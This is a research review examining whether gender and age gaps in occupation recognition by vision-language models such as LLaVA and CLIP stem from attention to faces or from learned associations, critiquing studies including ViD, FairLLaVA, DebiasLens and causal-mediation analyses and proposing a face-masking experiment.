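Information about age could be spread over many heads, or the phrases used to find it, such as "senior" and "grown-up", could be a poor match for how CLIP represents it. *When Is an Attention Head a Computational Unit?* gives a reason to take the first possibility seriously. It found that small transformers trained on artificial sequences with several independent hidden factors didn't need separate heads to track separate factors, and that the heads' combined contribution was what mattered.

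L23H4 was also one of the three age heads, so it may respond to a person's appearance more generally, and "gender head" may be too narrow a name for it.

### What a head adds and where it comes from

Ji and colleagues' explanation is about which regions of the photograph a model relies on. Ablation can't identify those regions because it removes a head's whole contribution, which is the result of two steps. In the formula for that contribution, the attention weights α_i determine how much the head draws on each patch, and the matrix W determines what it copies from each one.

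L23H4 might get its gender information mainly from the faces of female doctors or from their clothes, or it might attend evenly to the whole picture and copy only what is related to gender. Ablating the head would have the same effect in all three cases, but only the first would clearly fit Ji and colleagues' account.

A learned association between women and nursing fits the results at least as well, because signs of gender anywhere in the picture could trigger it.

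Gandelsman and colleagues' method can split one head's contribution by patch, so researchers could use it to compare the total that L23H4 copies from patches on the face with the total it copies from patches on the clothes. Yasser and colleagues combined the patches before they ranked the heads. A split by patch would be imperfect, because the encoder mixes information across patches. Researchers could also change the attention weights and leave W alone, which is closer to what attention masking does in remedies such as *ViD*.

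### LLaVA skips the last layer of CLIP

L23H4 can't explain LLaVA's errors, because it is in CLIP's last layer, which LLaVA doesn't use. In the documentation for Hugging Face's *LLaVa*, a widely used version of the software, the setting that selects the CLIP layer defaults to −2, the second-to-last layer. The model's developers made this choice from the start. In *Visual Instruction Tuning*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2023) tried both layers on a set of science questions and got 90.92% accuracy with the second-to-last and 89.96% with the last. They suspected that the last layer represents the image more globally and loses some local detail.

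A later comparison supports the choice. *Instruction-Guided Fusion of Multi-Layer Visual Features in Large Vision-Language Models* (2025) trained versions of LLaVA-1.5 on five CLIP layers. The second-to-last layer was best overall, though the last was best for questions that require knowledge.

Yasser and colleagues' setup differs from LLaVA in two further ways. They measured contributions only to the class token, which LLaVA's language model doesn't receive. *Towards Interpreting Visual Information Processing in Vision-Language Models* (2024) describes LLaVA's 576 image tokens as corresponding to the patches. They also used a CLIP trained on LAION-2B, a public collection of captioned images, whereas LLaVA's vision encoder starts from OpenAI's own CLIP, according to the chip company Cerebras. There is no reason to expect head 4 of a given layer to serve the same purpose in two separately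 trained networks.

The other three heads are in layers that LLaVA does use, but they had much smaller effects. Some other vision-language models take their image tokens from the last layer, including two versions of InternVL, a family of open models (*Rethinking Visual Layer Selection in Multimodal LLMs*, 2025). A head like L23H4 could matter in such a model if it affects the patches as well as the class token.

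LLaVA receives information about gender, since it can name the gender of a person in a photograph almost perfectly. But the ablation results don't show which part of its encoder supplies that information, or how it affects the recognition of nurses.

### How causal mediation works

The studies that compare the image and language sides use causal mediation analysis, which measures how much of a cause's effect passes through an intermediate variable, called the mediator. Vig, Gehrmann and colleagues (2020) explain it in *Causal Mediation Analysis for Interpreting Neural NLP* with the example of a drug that treats a disease but causes headaches. Patients with headaches take aspirin, which also affects the disease. The drug therefore has a direct effect on the disease and an indirect effect in which aspirin is the mediator.

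In a model, the mediator can be a neuron, a head or a layer. Vig and colleagues gave GPT-2, a text-only language model, the words "The nurse said that" and compared the probabilities of "he" and "she" as the next word:

ratio = p(he) / p(she) = 3.1% / 22.4% ≈ 0.14

Replacing "nurse" with "man" raised the ratio from 0.14 to 31.5% / 2.4% ≈ 13.1. The total effect is the relative change, 13.1 / 0.14 − 1, or about 93.

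To measure one neuron's indirect effect, the researchers keep "nurse" in the text but set the neuron to the value it has when "man" replaces "nurse". If this raised the ratio from 0.14 to a hypothetical 0.21, the indirect effect would be 0.21 / 0.14 − 1 = 0.5. To measure the direct effect, they change "nurse" to "man" in the text but hold the neuron at its "nurse" value.

This is easier with a model than with patients because a researcher can run the same sentence through the model both with and without an intervention, as often as necessary. In GPT-2, a relatively small number of components carried much of the effect.

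### Removing people from the image

Weng, Gao and colleagues (2024), in *Images Speak Louder than Words*, applied the method to GLIP, a model that takes an image and a list of object names and finds those objects in the image. GLIP has an image encoder, a text encoder and layers that combine image and text information.

They measured bias in false alarms, where the model reports an object that isn't in the photograph. For each object, they took the absolute difference between the false alarm rates for photographs of men and photographs of women, then summed these differences across objects. GLIP more often falsely reported pets and furniture in photographs of women, and vehicles in photographs of men.

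They then removed gender information in two ways, by masking the pixels showing the person and by replacing words such as "man" and "woman" in the text with "person".

| Test set | Bias before | Person masked | Gender words replaced |
|---|---|---|---|
| MSCOCO | 1.434 | 0.967 (−32.6%) | 1.212 (−15.5%) |
| PASCAL-SENTENCE | 0.763 | 0.664 (−13.0%) | 0.720 (−5.6%) |

Masking the person reduced the bias more than twice as much on both sets. When Weng and colleagues applied the change only to the image encoder's attention heads, they got about 53% of the effect of masking the image itself.

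However, masking a person removes much more information than replacing a few words in the text. Besides gender, the mask removes the person's clothes, posture and anything else it covers, while the text is only a list of object names. Weng and colleagues say this simple text probably contributed to the result.

Some of the measured bias is also noise. Comparing two random halves of the photographs of men gave a score of 0.278 on MSCOCO and 0.341 on PASCAL-SENTENCE. The same test on photographs of women gave 0.359 and 0.381. These halves are smaller than the groups in the main comparison, which adds noise, but chance could still account for a large part of the 0.763 on PASCAL-SENTENCE.

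The finding that images matter more therefore applies to a particular object detector and to objects that aren't in the image. It doesn't show which part of LLaVA causes it to miss a nurse in an image.

### Changing the gender in the question

*Mechanism-Level Evaluation for Vision-Language Models* (September 2026) found instead that language layers respond most. Zhao, Wang and colleagues tested models including LLaVA-1.5 and InstructBLIP, an open model with a more elaborate connector between its vision encoder and language model. They kept the photograph unchanged and asked questions such as "Is there a male nurse in the photo?", first with the person's recorded gender and then with the opposite one.

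To test a layer, they ran the model on the question with the opposite gender and mixed in that layer's activations from the other run:

new activations = 0.4 × (recorded gender) + 0.6 × (opposite gender)

They then measured how much the tendency to answer "yes" changed. The table shows this change for FACET photographs, as a share of the total effect of swapping the word.

| Model | Language layer 0 | Language layer 16 | Language layer 31 | Vision layers |
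|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5 (7B) | 33% | 59% | 65% | 34–35% |
| LLaVA-1.5 (13B) | 82% | 107% | 111% | 78–79% |
| InstructBLIP (7B) | 11% | 39% | 50% | about 0% |

A share can exceed 100% because the rest of the effect can go in the opposite direction.

At least for LLaVA, the experiment's design determined the result of the comparison between vision and language in advance. LLaVA's vision encoder never receives the question, so mixing the activations from the two runs should leave the vision layers unchanged, and their share should be zero.

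The reported 34% to 35% therefore needs another explanation. Another table in the same paper lists zero for the first and last vision layers. The first language layer has almost the same share, 33%, so an error in the procedure may have affected the language results too.

The increase from early to late language layers is also weaker evidence than it seems, because the researchers replaced only 40% of a layer's output with the output from the other run. If they had replaced all of it, every later layer would have received exactly what it received in the other run. The model would then have given that run's answer whichever layer they chose, so every layer would have accounted for 100% of the effect. The differences between layers appear only because the replacement was partial, and they partly reflect how later layers process a mixture of the two runs.

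A large total effect isn't necessarily evidence of bias. If a photograph shows a male nurse, the right answer is "yes" when the question asks about a male nurse and "no" when it asks about a female nurse, so a perfect model would change its answer completely. A large effect could therefore mean that the model is good at checking whether the photograph matches the gender in the question. Because the question mentions gender, it isn't neutral in the sense used for accuracy gaps, and the results don't show which layers make a model miss male nurses when the question is neutral.

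### Two negative results

Zhao and colleagues also looked for natural indirect effects, meaning effects that pass through a layer when nobody replaces its activations. Three statistical methods all put them at about zero. Forcing new activations into a layer changed the answer, but the methods found no sign that the layer transmitted the effect of the gender word in normal use. In their limitations section, Zhao and colleagues conclude that their results show where replacement changes the output and not how bias arises. (Their main tables do list natural indirect effects well above zero in size, but these mostly repeat the values from the forced replacements.)

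The estimates are probably near zero mainly because of how the effect was measured. Everything that affects the answer has to pass through the last language layer, so the effect of the gender word must pass through it too. The statistical methods summarized the layer's thousands of activation components as a single number, which may have missed the difference between the two questions.

The other negative result is that a layer's sensitivity was a poor guide to where to intervene. Zhao and colleagues reduced some of the feed-forward weights in each of six layers of the smaller LLaVA-1.5 and measured the change in a bias score on 1,000 FACET photographs. The correlation between a layer's sensitivity and the change was only 0.33. Language layer 16 had the second-highest sensitivity of the six, but weakening it changed the score by just 0.003. Weakening vision layer 0 changed the score by about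 0.18, as did weakening language layer 31, which was about twice as sensitive.

With six layers, a correlation of 0.33 can't be distinguished from zero. But the published values give a correlation of about −0.18 between the size of a layer's sensitivity and the change in the score, so the more sensitive layers tended to have slightly smaller changes.

The result for one of the six layers also shows that something was wrong with the scores. Weakening the last vision layer changed the score by 0.161, whether the researchers reduced the weights by 10% or by half. The standard version of LLaVA skips that layer, so weakening it should not have changed the score at all. About 0.16 of the change for the other vision layers may therefore be an artefact too. Zhao and colleagues suspect that the intervention didn't reach the last layer, and warn that weakening the vision encoder may simply damage the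 model's ability to process images.

The negative result is still a useful warning that, even when the measurement is sound, the layer where replacing activations changes the answer most may not be the layer where a permanent change would reduce bias.

### Why the studies disagree

The results from GLIP and LLaVA are compatible because the two studies tested different things. Weng and colleagues removed gender from the images given to GLIP, measured the objects it wrongly reported, and found a large effect from the image. Zhao and colleagues changed the gender named in the questions given to LLaVA, measured its answers, and found a large effect in the layers that process the question. GLIP also matches regions of a picture to a short list of names, whereas LLaVA answers through a large language model.

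Neither study traces the path from a person's visible gender to the model's answer to a neutral question, which is what matters for an accuracy gap. Researchers could trace it by asking LLaVA a neutral question about two versions of a photograph of a nurse, edited so that only the face differs.

If the model recognized only the version with the woman's face, researchers could copy activations from that run into the other, a few tokens and one layer at a time. If copying the image tokens for the face corrected the answer, while copying those for the scrubs did nothing, that would show that the error depended on information at the face. To test whether the model also drew less on the scrubs, as Ji and colleagues propose, researchers would have to rerun the failed version with the attention weights from the successful run, leaving the tokens' own information unchanged. If the answer stayed wrong,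 a shift in attention wouldn't be enough to explain the error.

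## Does changing attention or removing demographic information close the gaps?

Several methods reduce differences in how vision-language models treat demographic groups, but research on them has not shown that attention to faces causes a model to fail to recognize male nurses. One method changes attention, but it was tested on whether the model names a person's gender correctly. Another removes demographic information and narrows some accuracy gaps, but only in medical images, which rarely show a face.

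Trying a remedy can test what causes a gap. If Ji and colleagues are right, reducing the influence of the face should raise recall for male nurses without lowering it much for female nurses. Suppose recall starts at 0.75 for men and 0.90 for women. A rise to 0.87 for men, with no change for women, would support their explanation. If recall fell to 0.60 for both, the gap would close only because the model had become worse for both groups.

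The remedy also has to target only the suspected cause, or its success won't show why the gap exists. Making a model answer "yes" more readily for men, for example, would narrow the gap whatever its cause. Asking a model to reason step by step changes many things at once, so the result is also hard to interpret.

### The five masks in ViD

*ViD* changes attention while a model produces its answer and needs no extra training. It assumes that models rely too heavily on word associations. For example, a model might call a female guard a man because its training text links guards with men.

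In each attention head, the method adds a mask M to the scores that determine the attention weights:

weights = softmax(QKᵀ / √d + M)

Q and K contain the query and key vectors of all the tokens. An entry of 0 in M does not change the connection between two tokens, while an entry of −∞ gives it a weight of zero, so one token can no longer use information from the other.

The researchers compared five masks in LLaVA, using 5,000 FACET images with equal numbers of men and women. Coverage is the share of outputs that name a gender.

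| Pattern | Connections it keeps | Score | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unmodified model | All the usual ones | 0.9274 | 100% |
| Visual-only | Image tokens draw on image tokens | 0.9995 | 9.3% |
| Language-only | Text tokens draw on text tokens | 0.9988 | 4.9% |
| Visual-to-language | Text tokens draw on image tokens | 0.9908 | 95.8% |
| Language-to-visual | Image tokens draw on text tokens | 0.9994 | 0.2% |
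| Both directions | Text and image tokens draw on each other | 0.9938 | 90.4% |

They chose the visual-to-language pattern, which had a high score and the best coverage of the five patterns. With three of the other four, the model hardly ever named a gender.

The paper's explanation of why the method works doesn't fit LLaVA well. According to the paper, the mask stops language from distorting how the model represents the image. But LLaVA's image tokens come before the question and can't attend to it even in the unmodified model, so any benefit must come from a change in what the text tokens attend to. It is also unclear whether the method strengthens or weakens the flow from image to text. The paper mostly describes strengthening it, but defines the settings for early, middle and late layers as controlling how much to suppress it.

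### What ViD's scores measure

The main table probably shows the share of correct answers, although the printed formula defines an error rate. The formula gives an output 0 if it names the right gender, 1 if it names the wrong one and 2 if it names none, and it averages the scores after excluding the 2s. Lower would then be better, but the main results treat 1 as the best score. Under the formula, LLaVA's result would mean that it gets the gender wrong for 93% of people, which can't be right for a model that identifies gender almost perfectly.

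In another table, the paper does treat lower scores as better. The score for occupations in FACET falls there from 0.114 to 0.097, which is the 14.7% reduction in the paper's summary. The main table implies a far larger effect on the same dataset, with the error rate falling from about 7% to under 1%.

The results also don't seem to match a calculation that excludes outputs without a gender. With the language-to-visual mask, only nine outputs included a gender, so their average could be 1 or 0.889, but not the reported 0.9994. That score would fit three mistakes among all 5,000 images, with every output without a gender counted as a success.

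Because coverage matters a great deal, the last column below counts an output without a gender as a miss. It is calculated from the published scores and coverage for LLaVA.

| Test set | Right gender, unmodified | Score with ViD | Coverage with ViD | Right gender with ViD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FACET | 92.7% | 99.3% | 95.4% | about 95% |
| MS COCO | 67.1% | 99.8% | 91.2% | about 91% |
| FairFace | 96.6% | 98.0% | 95.4% | about 93% |

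The improvement remains large on MS COCO but shrinks to about two points on FACET and becomes a loss on FairFace. Leaving out someone's gender isn't necessarily a fault in a description, but it means that the scores can't be treated as accuracy.

General ability changed little on average. On MMMU, a set of university-level questions with images, LLaVA's score fell from 32.4 to 31.8. On POPE, which asks whether particular objects are in a picture, its accuracy rose from 82.6% to 83.1%.

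But LLaVA's recall on POPE fell from 82.3% to 75.8%. It missed more objects that were in the image, though it also reported fewer that weren't. POPE's questions have the same form as "Is there a nurse in the image?", so the method could also make LLaVA miss more nurses. The study doesn't measure recall for occupations by gender, so we don't know whether any such loss would be larger for men or for women.

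### Too little of the image or too much of the face?

*ViD* is based on the view that models use the image too little, while Ji and colleagues think that models rely too much on one part of it. Both can be true because the relevant evidence depends on the question. If a model is asked whether a guard is a man or a woman, the face is relevant and the uniform is misleading. The uniform becomes the relevant evidence, and the face can mislead, if the question is whether there is a guard in the picture.

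*When Words Speak Louder than Images* (Fang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) also supports the first diagnosis. It traces some wrong answers to statistical tendencies of the language model that override what the image shows. In a model with these tendencies, the face could still account for too much of the image's remaining influence.

Increasing the influence of the whole image wouldn't necessarily correct that share. In an invented example, the text contributes −0.3 to the score for "yes", a male nurse's scrubs contribute +1.0 and his face contributes −0.8. The total is −0.1, so the model answers "no". Doubling the image's influence gives −0.3 + 2.0 − 1.6 = +0.1, and the answer becomes "yes". But if his face contributes −1.2, doubling the image's influence lowers the total from −0.5 to −0.7, and the model still answers "no".

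Testing the explanation by Ji and colleagues requires changing the influence of the face separately from that of the scrubs, which *ViD* doesn't do.

### Training a model to carry less demographic information

Bhosale, Wasi and colleagues (2026), in *FairLLaVA*, took a different approach. They fine-tuned a medical version of LLaVA so that its internal vectors would contain less information about a patient's age, sex and race. Their measure of that information is mutual information:

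I(a; h) = E[log(P(a, h) / (P(a) · P(h)))]

Here *a* is the attribute, *h* is the vector from a layer of the language model, and E is the average over patients. The value is zero if the vector contains no information about the attribute, and it rises as the attribute becomes easier to predict from it.

Nobody can calculate this exactly for vectors with thousands of components, so the method trains a small classifier φ to predict the attribute and uses an estimate:

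penalty = average of log φ(a_i | h_i) − average of log φ(a_i | h_j)

The first term uses each patient's own vector, and the second uses vectors from other patients. Suppose the classifier gives the correct sex a probability of 0.9 and half the patients are women. The first term is then log 0.9, or −0.11. About half the other patients have the same sex, so the second term is (log 0.9 + log 0.1)/2, or −1.20. The penalty is the difference, about 1.1. If the vectors contained no information about sex, the classifier would give each sex a probability of 0.5 and the penalty would be zero.

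For each batch of images, the training first improves the classifier, then holds it fixed and changes the language model and connector. The second step lowers the penalty but also rewards accurate reports, so that the model doesn't discard useful medical information. The vision encoder stays the same.

### Gaps in chest X-ray reports

The main test used MIMIC-CXR, a collection of chest X-rays with about 400,000 training images and 2,500 test images. The model wrote a report on each test image, and the researchers used two scores to compare that report with a radiologist's. RadGraph-F1 measures how well the findings and their locations match. GREEN uses a language model to count clinically significant errors. Both scores go up to 100, and higher is better.

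The table compares the gaps for LLaVA-Rad, an existing model for X-ray reports, with those for the model trained to reduce information about all three attributes. The last two columns hold the other attributes fixed, so the age gap, for instance, is measured only among patients of the same race and sex.

| Gap in points | LLaVA-Rad | With penalty | LLaVA-Rad, others fixed | With penalty, others fixed |
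|---|---|---|---|---|
| Race, RadGraph-F1 | 6.2 | 3.5 | 3.6 | 3.3 |
| Age, RadGraph-F1 | 20.0 | 5.6 | 10.4 | 7.3 |
| Sex, RadGraph-F1 | 2.2 | 0.5 | 1.2 | 1.1 |
| Race, GREEN | 8.0 | 10.0 | 6.3 | 4.8 |
| Age, GREEN | 16.9 | 12.3 | 17.3 | 12.9 |
| Sex, GREEN | 2.3 | 1.8 | 3.5 | 2.7 |

The comparison that holds the other attributes fixed is fairer because age, sex and race are correlated among the patients. All six gaps narrowed in that comparison, whereas the race gap on GREEN widened in the simple one. But the largest improvement looks much smaller, with the age gap on RadGraph-F1 falling by 3 points instead of 14.

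Overall quality fell slightly, from 29.8 to 28.5 on RadGraph-F1 and from 35.8 to 34.3 on GREEN, so at least one group must have received worse reports. The gaps alone don't show whether reports improved for the worst-served group. The age gap is also uncertain because the youngest group had only 87 members in the paper's breakdown of 2,000 test cases.

The best evidence about cause comes from versions of the model that each targeted one attribute. With the other attributes fixed, the version that targeted an attribute had the smallest gap for it in five of six comparisons. For example, the age gap on GREEN was 14.9 points for the version that targeted age, compared with 16.9 and 16.0 for the versions that targeted race and sex. If further training narrowed the gaps for some unrelated reason, the choice of target shouldn't matter. Some of the differences are tiny, though, such as 1.81 against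 1.84 for sex.

Bhosale and colleagues also matched each patient with a similar patient from another group who had the same recorded findings. The RadGraph-F1 gap between matched patients fell from 13.7 to 6.7 points for race, from 27.4 to 20.3 for age and from 17.9 to 16.9 for sex. These gaps are much larger than the gaps between groups, probably because they include ordinary differences between individual patients. Matching patients within the same group would show how large those differences are.

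A cruder method of removing demographic information, using a classifier trained in advance, reduced the race gap on GREEN to 3.0 points but did much more damage to overall quality, which dropped to 9.4. Age and sex can be medically relevant, so a model may lose useful information along with the shortcut.

### Smaller effects on other medical images

The gaps barely changed on PadChest, another collection of chest X-rays. The age gap on GREEN fell from 31.5 points to 30.5, and the sex gap from 4.8 to 4.6. Overall quality rose slightly, from 39.8 to 40.0. If demographic information in the model's vectors were the main source of these gaps, successfully removing it should have narrowed them more.

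The third dataset, HAM10000, contains 10,015 photographs of skin lesions in seven diagnostic categories. The model answered questions about them, which makes this test the closest to visual question answering. However, the results come only as equity-scaled scores:

equity-scaled score = overall score / (1 + gap)

For diagnostic accuracy, this score rose from 14.1 to 19.6 for sex and from 2.0 to 2.6 for age. A higher score can come from better accuracy, a smaller gap or both. If both models were 80% accurate (a hypothetical figure), these scores would mean that the sex gap fell from 4.7 to 3.1 points and the age gap from 39 to 29.

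The training may also not have removed all the demographic information, because the penalty measures only what one small classifier can detect. A new classifier might still recover a patient's sex or race, and Bhosale and colleagues do not report testing this. Any remaining gap could come from information the method missed or from something else, such as differences in the images.

For the question about nurses, the study makes it more plausible that demographic information can lower accuracy for some groups. It can't show that looking at faces is responsible, because chest X-rays contain no faces and the penalty applies to whole vectors, wherever in the image the information came from.

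### Switching off "social neurons"

DebiasLens, a method from An, Jang and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretable Debiasing of Vision-Language Models for Social Fairness*, removes narrower pieces of information. It uses a sparse autoencoder, a small network that converts a vector *v* into a longer one, *z*, in which most values are zero, and then reconstructs the original:

z = ReLU(W₁(v − b₁)), v̂ = W₂z + b₂

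ReLU replaces negative values with zero. Training rewards an accurate reconstruction v̂ and penalizes large values in *z*. Ideally, each component of *z*, called a neuron, then corresponds to one recognizable thing, such as a beard.

An and colleagues trained the autoencoder on faces without demographic labels, then used labels to find the "social neurons". A neuron qualified for women, for example, if it was active for at least 90% of women but fewer than 90% of men. Among these, the researchers picked the neuron with the highest average activity for women. The rule doesn't require a large difference between groups, so a neuron active for 91% of women and 89% of men would qualify.

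To switch off a social neuron, the method sets it to zero and reconstructs the vector. It then blends the result with the original, usually in this proportion:

new vector = 0.6 × reconstruction + 0.4 × original

An and colleagues asked LLaVA-1.5 about occupations, feelings and skills, such as working under pressure, and measured the share of prompts for which its tendency to answer "yes" differed significantly between photographs of men and women. That share fell from 62% to 50%, and general ability stayed about the same. Another test gave InternVL2 credit for answering that the picture didn't provide enough information, and its accuracy on questions about gender rose from 83.8% to 86.7%.

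These tests measure whether a model draws unwarranted conclusions from someone's appearance, not whether it recognizes a visible occupation equally well for men and women.

The results for CLIP also cast doubt on the effect of switching off gender neurons. An and colleagues used CLIP to retrieve faces for neutral descriptions and measured skew, which is how far the results departed from an equal mix of groups. Gender skew was about 19 without the method. With the full reconstruction, it fell to 10.5 when they switched off gender neurons and 10.6 when they switched off random ones. Most of the improvement therefore came from replacing the vector with its reconstruction. That replacement also cut accuracy on an easy test of object recognition from 99.5% to 59.1%.

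Switching off age and race neurons had clearer effects. Age skew was 72.7 with age neurons switched off, compared with 90.1 with random neurons switched off. Race skew was 43.5 with race neurons switched off, compared with 57.6 for random neurons. This is evidence that the image encoder has specific neurons for age and race, but there is hardly any evidence of them for gender, the attribute with the most stable accuracy gaps in FACET.

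### Mixing in the opposite gender

Two other methods combine an image of a person with a version showing the opposite gender. Weng and colleagues' method, designed for the object detector GLIP, finds each face, estimates its gender and replaces it with a stock photograph of a face of the opposite gender. It then averages the features of the original and edited images.

This reduced the difference in false alarms between photographs of men and women by 22% on MSCOCO and 9% on PASCAL-SENTENCE, about two thirds of the reduction from hiding the whole person. General detection performance fell only from 46.6 to 46.2. Faces therefore seem to contribute to GLIP's false alarms, but the estimates are noisy and most of the difference remained.

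When *ViD* applied this remedy to LLaVA, the model's score on FACET fell from 0.927 to 0.737. The drop is unsurprising because the score is higher when the model names the right gender, and the remedy obscures gender. A method can lower this score and still help a model recognize male nurses.

In *Mitigating Bias in Large Vision-Language Models via Counterfactual Ensemble Decoding*, Xiao, Liu and colleagues (2026) changed the gender information inside the model. They trained simple classifiers to find a direction in the image vectors that corresponds to gender, moved each vector towards the opposite gender, and combined the model's predictions from the original and changed vectors.

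One of their tests is close to a neutral question. It asks the model to choose between two occupations, such as lawyer and legal secretary, using pairs of synthetic images that show the same occupation but different genders. Bias is the change in the probability of choosing an occupation when the gender changes. The test uses ten pairs of occupations with especially strong bias, so the figures don't represent occupations in general.

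| Model | Bias before | Bias after | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5 | 23.2 | 7.9 | 68.5% | 68.9% |
| Qwen3-VL | 15.7 | 4.1 | 77.7% | 76.0% |
| InternVL2 | 16.2 | 9.1 | 76.1% | 78.8% |

The first column shows that changing a person's apparent gender can change which occupation a model recognizes. This is more direct evidence of a causal effect than comparing photographs of different people, as long as the synthetic images differ only in gender.

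The reduction in bias is less informative about how the effect arises, because combining a model's predictions for a man and a woman makes the two results more alike. In one example with a legal secretary, the probability of the right answer was 94% for the original image and 77% for the version with the opposite gender. The method changed these to 76% and 82%, so the gap shrank mostly because the model became less sure of an answer it had already got right.

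Another method in the same test, meant to erase the gender direction from the image vectors, reduced LLaVA-1.5's bias only from 23.2 to 22.4. Gender information probably remained elsewhere in the vectors, so a failed removal like this one doesn't show that gender is irrelevant.

### What the remedies imply about the cause

The methods change different things and measure different outcomes, so their reductions in "bias" can't be ranked against one another.

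| Study | What it changes | What it measures | What the result implies |
|---|---|---|---|
| *ViD* | Attention between text and image tokens | Whether the output names the right gender | The balance between text and image affects how a model names gender |
| Bhosale and colleagues | Information about age, sex and race in the language model | Report quality and diagnostic accuracy by group | Demographic information probably contributes to some gaps in medical images |
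| An and colleagues | Neurons in a sparse autoencoder | Mix of faces retrieved, differences in "yes" answers, and unwarranted answers | Specific neurons affect age and race skew, with little sign of the same for gender |
| Weng and colleagues | Faces in the image features | False alarms in photographs of men and women | Faces contribute to some false alarms |
| Xiao and colleagues | Apparent gender in the image vectors | Choice of occupation when gender changes | Apparent gender affects the recognition of occupations |

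The last three rows and the ablation of heads in CLIP concern how a model uses demographic information. None of the five studies separates attention to the face from attention to the clothes.

### The experiment that is missing

A direct test would cover the face and exposed skin, or reduce the model's attention to them, and then measure accuracy by group on a neutral question. A non-exhaustive search of preprints found no such study.

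Tools for removing faces from images already exist. *Anatomy of a Feeling* (2025) used an automatic face detector to cover faces with a plain color and measure how much a model relied on them to recognize emotions. *Privacy Blur* (2025) found that obscuring faces in image datasets lowered overall accuracy only slightly. This suggests that models can do without faces for many tasks, but accuracy could have changed in opposite directions for men and women without affecting the average much.

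The edited photographs in *Measuring Social Bias in Vision-Language Models with Face-Only Counterfactuals from Real Photos* would allow a quick first test, but only eight of the originals show nurses, too few to estimate a gap reliably.

A larger experiment could use FACET's photographs of nurses and guitarists, whose gender gaps are in opposite directions. Each photograph would appear in four versions: unaltered, with the face and exposed skin covered, with an equal area of background covered, and with the clothes and equipment covered. People would first confirm that they could recognize the occupation without seeing the face. The model would also be asked about an occupation that isn't in the picture, to check whether covering the face makes it answer "yes" more often.

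The explanations predict different results. In this invented example, recall for nurses starts at 0.75 for men and 0.90 for women.

| Explanation | Men, face covered | Women, face covered |
|---|---|---|
| The face draws the model away from the scrubs | 0.86 | 0.91 |
| A man's face counts against "nurse" and a woman's counts for it | 0.84 | 0.84 |
| The men's scrubs are harder for the model to recognize | 0.74 | 0.89 |

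The gap shrinks in the first two rows, but in the second, women's recall falls because the model has lost a useful cue. The results could be less clear in practice, since a model might both attend too little to the scrubs and treat a man's face as evidence against "nurse".

Changing attention inside the model could separate those two effects. Suppose an attention head gives the face a weight of 0.30, the scrubs 0.20 and everything else 0.50. Blocking the face removes its information, but it also raises the weight on the scrubs to 0.20/0.70, or about 0.29, because the remaining weights must add up to 1.

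Researchers could therefore run a second version that keeps all the attention weights the same and replaces only what the head copies from the face with an average over many photographs. If men's recall rises only when the scrubs gain attention weight, the face was drawing attention away from the scrubs. If it rises equally in both versions, information from the face was making the model more likely to answer "no". As a control, researchers could block random image tokens with the same total attention weight.

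Blocking attention to the face's tokens wouldn't remove all information about the face, because the vision encoder has already mixed some of it into other tokens. Covering the face in the photograph avoids this problem, so the experiment needs both methods.

FACET has enough nurses for a useful test of the gender gap. Suppose covering the face corrects the model's answer for 10% of 300 male nurses and makes a correct answer wrong for 2%. Accuracy for male nurses would rise by 8 percentage points, with a margin of error of about 4. The age gap would be much harder to test because FACET has few older nurses.

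## Could learned associations explain the gaps?

Learned associations explain the direction of the gender gaps better than attention does. Vision-language models recognize male nurses less often than female nurses, and female guitarists less often than male guitarists. This would be expected if most of the nurses in their training data were women and most of the guitarists were men. Tests with altered pictures also show that a strong association can lead a model to contradict what is plainly visible. The evidence lacks a comparison between how often men and women appear in an occupation in a model's training data and how often the model recognizes them in it.

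### How an association could cause an error

A model learns from examples which people, objects, settings and words tend to appear together. If most of the nurses in its training pictures are women, it learns to treat signs that a person is a woman as evidence for "nurse" and signs that a person is a man as evidence against it. In the invented example below, the model adds up the evidence and answers "yes" when the total is above zero.

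| Photograph of a nurse | Uniform | Gender | Total | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Woman, uniform clear | +3.0 | +1.0 | +4.0 | yes |
| Man, uniform clear | +3.0 | −1.0 | +2.0 | yes |
| Woman, uniform partly hidden | +0.5 | +1.0 | +1.5 | yes |
| Man, uniform partly hidden | +0.5 | −1.0 | −0.5 | no |

The model is right about both people when the uniform is clear. When the uniform is partly hidden, the association leads to the right answer for the woman and the wrong one for the man. If associations cause the gap, it should be widest in photographs that show few signs of the occupation.

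A learned association would explain why the face would matter more for male nurses and female referees, but the account by Ji and colleagues doesn't. If models associate nursing with women, they should also mistake women for nurses more often than they mistake men for nurses. CLIP did this in tests by Yasser and colleagues, labelling female doctors as nurses about twice as often as male doctors. A model that merely relied too little on people's clothes would also make mistakes, but there would be no reason to expect those mistakes to follow a stereotype.

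A learned association could be triggered by any sign of gender, not just the face. The test by Xiao and colleagues fits this explanation, because changing a person's apparent gender could change which occupation a model recognized.

### When the picture contradicts the association

Researchers can alter a familiar thing to show how strongly a model relies on what it has learned. *Vision Language Models are Biased* tested whether five models, including Gemini 2.5 Pro and OpenAI's o3, could count the legs or stripes in pictures such as a chicken with three legs and an Adidas-style logo with four stripes. *CounterCount* (Alzahrani, Bin Hemid and colleagues, 2026) tested 16 models on 554 pairs of images. One image in each pair has an unusual number of some part, such as four ears on a rabbit. *Seeing What Is Actually There* (2026) includes counting among its five types of question.

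| Test | Right, original images | Right, altered images | Usual number given for altered images |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Vision Language Models are Biased*, average of 5 models | 100% | 17% | 76% |
| *CounterCount*, average of 16 models | 92% | 50% | 39% |
| *Seeing What Is Actually There*, GPT-5, counting | 93% | 15% | 85% |

Poor counting can't explain most of these errors. In *CounterCount*, people were right about 97.5% of the altered images, and in 77% of their errors, the models gave the usual number. If the models just counted badly, their errors would be spread over other numbers too. Newer models have the same problem. Anthropic's Sonnet 5 was right about 96.9% of the original images and 47.5% of the altered ones.

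The vision encoders' output also contained the relevant detail. In *Vision Language Models are Biased*, a simple classifier trained on that output reached 95% accuracy at counting legs, while the complete models got only about 2% of the altered animals right.

The association seems to start from what the model recognizes in the picture. Accuracy hardly changed when Alzahrani and colleagues replaced the subject's name in the question (for example, "parrot" with "animal"), but it rose by 4.3 points when they blurred everything except the parts to be counted. In *Vision Language Models are Biased*, removing or changing the background had a larger effect, raising accuracy from 17% to 38% and cutting the share of usual answers from 76% to 35%. Similarly, recognizing a man could make "nurse" less likely before the model has made full use of his clothes.

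Gender associations should be much weaker than these, though, because dogs almost never have five legs, while any large collection of photographs contains male nurses. Learned expectations also don't always override what is in the image. On the industrial images in *Seeing What Is Actually There*, GPT-5 was correct on 85% of the altered versions but only 73% of the originals.

### Could the association work through attention?

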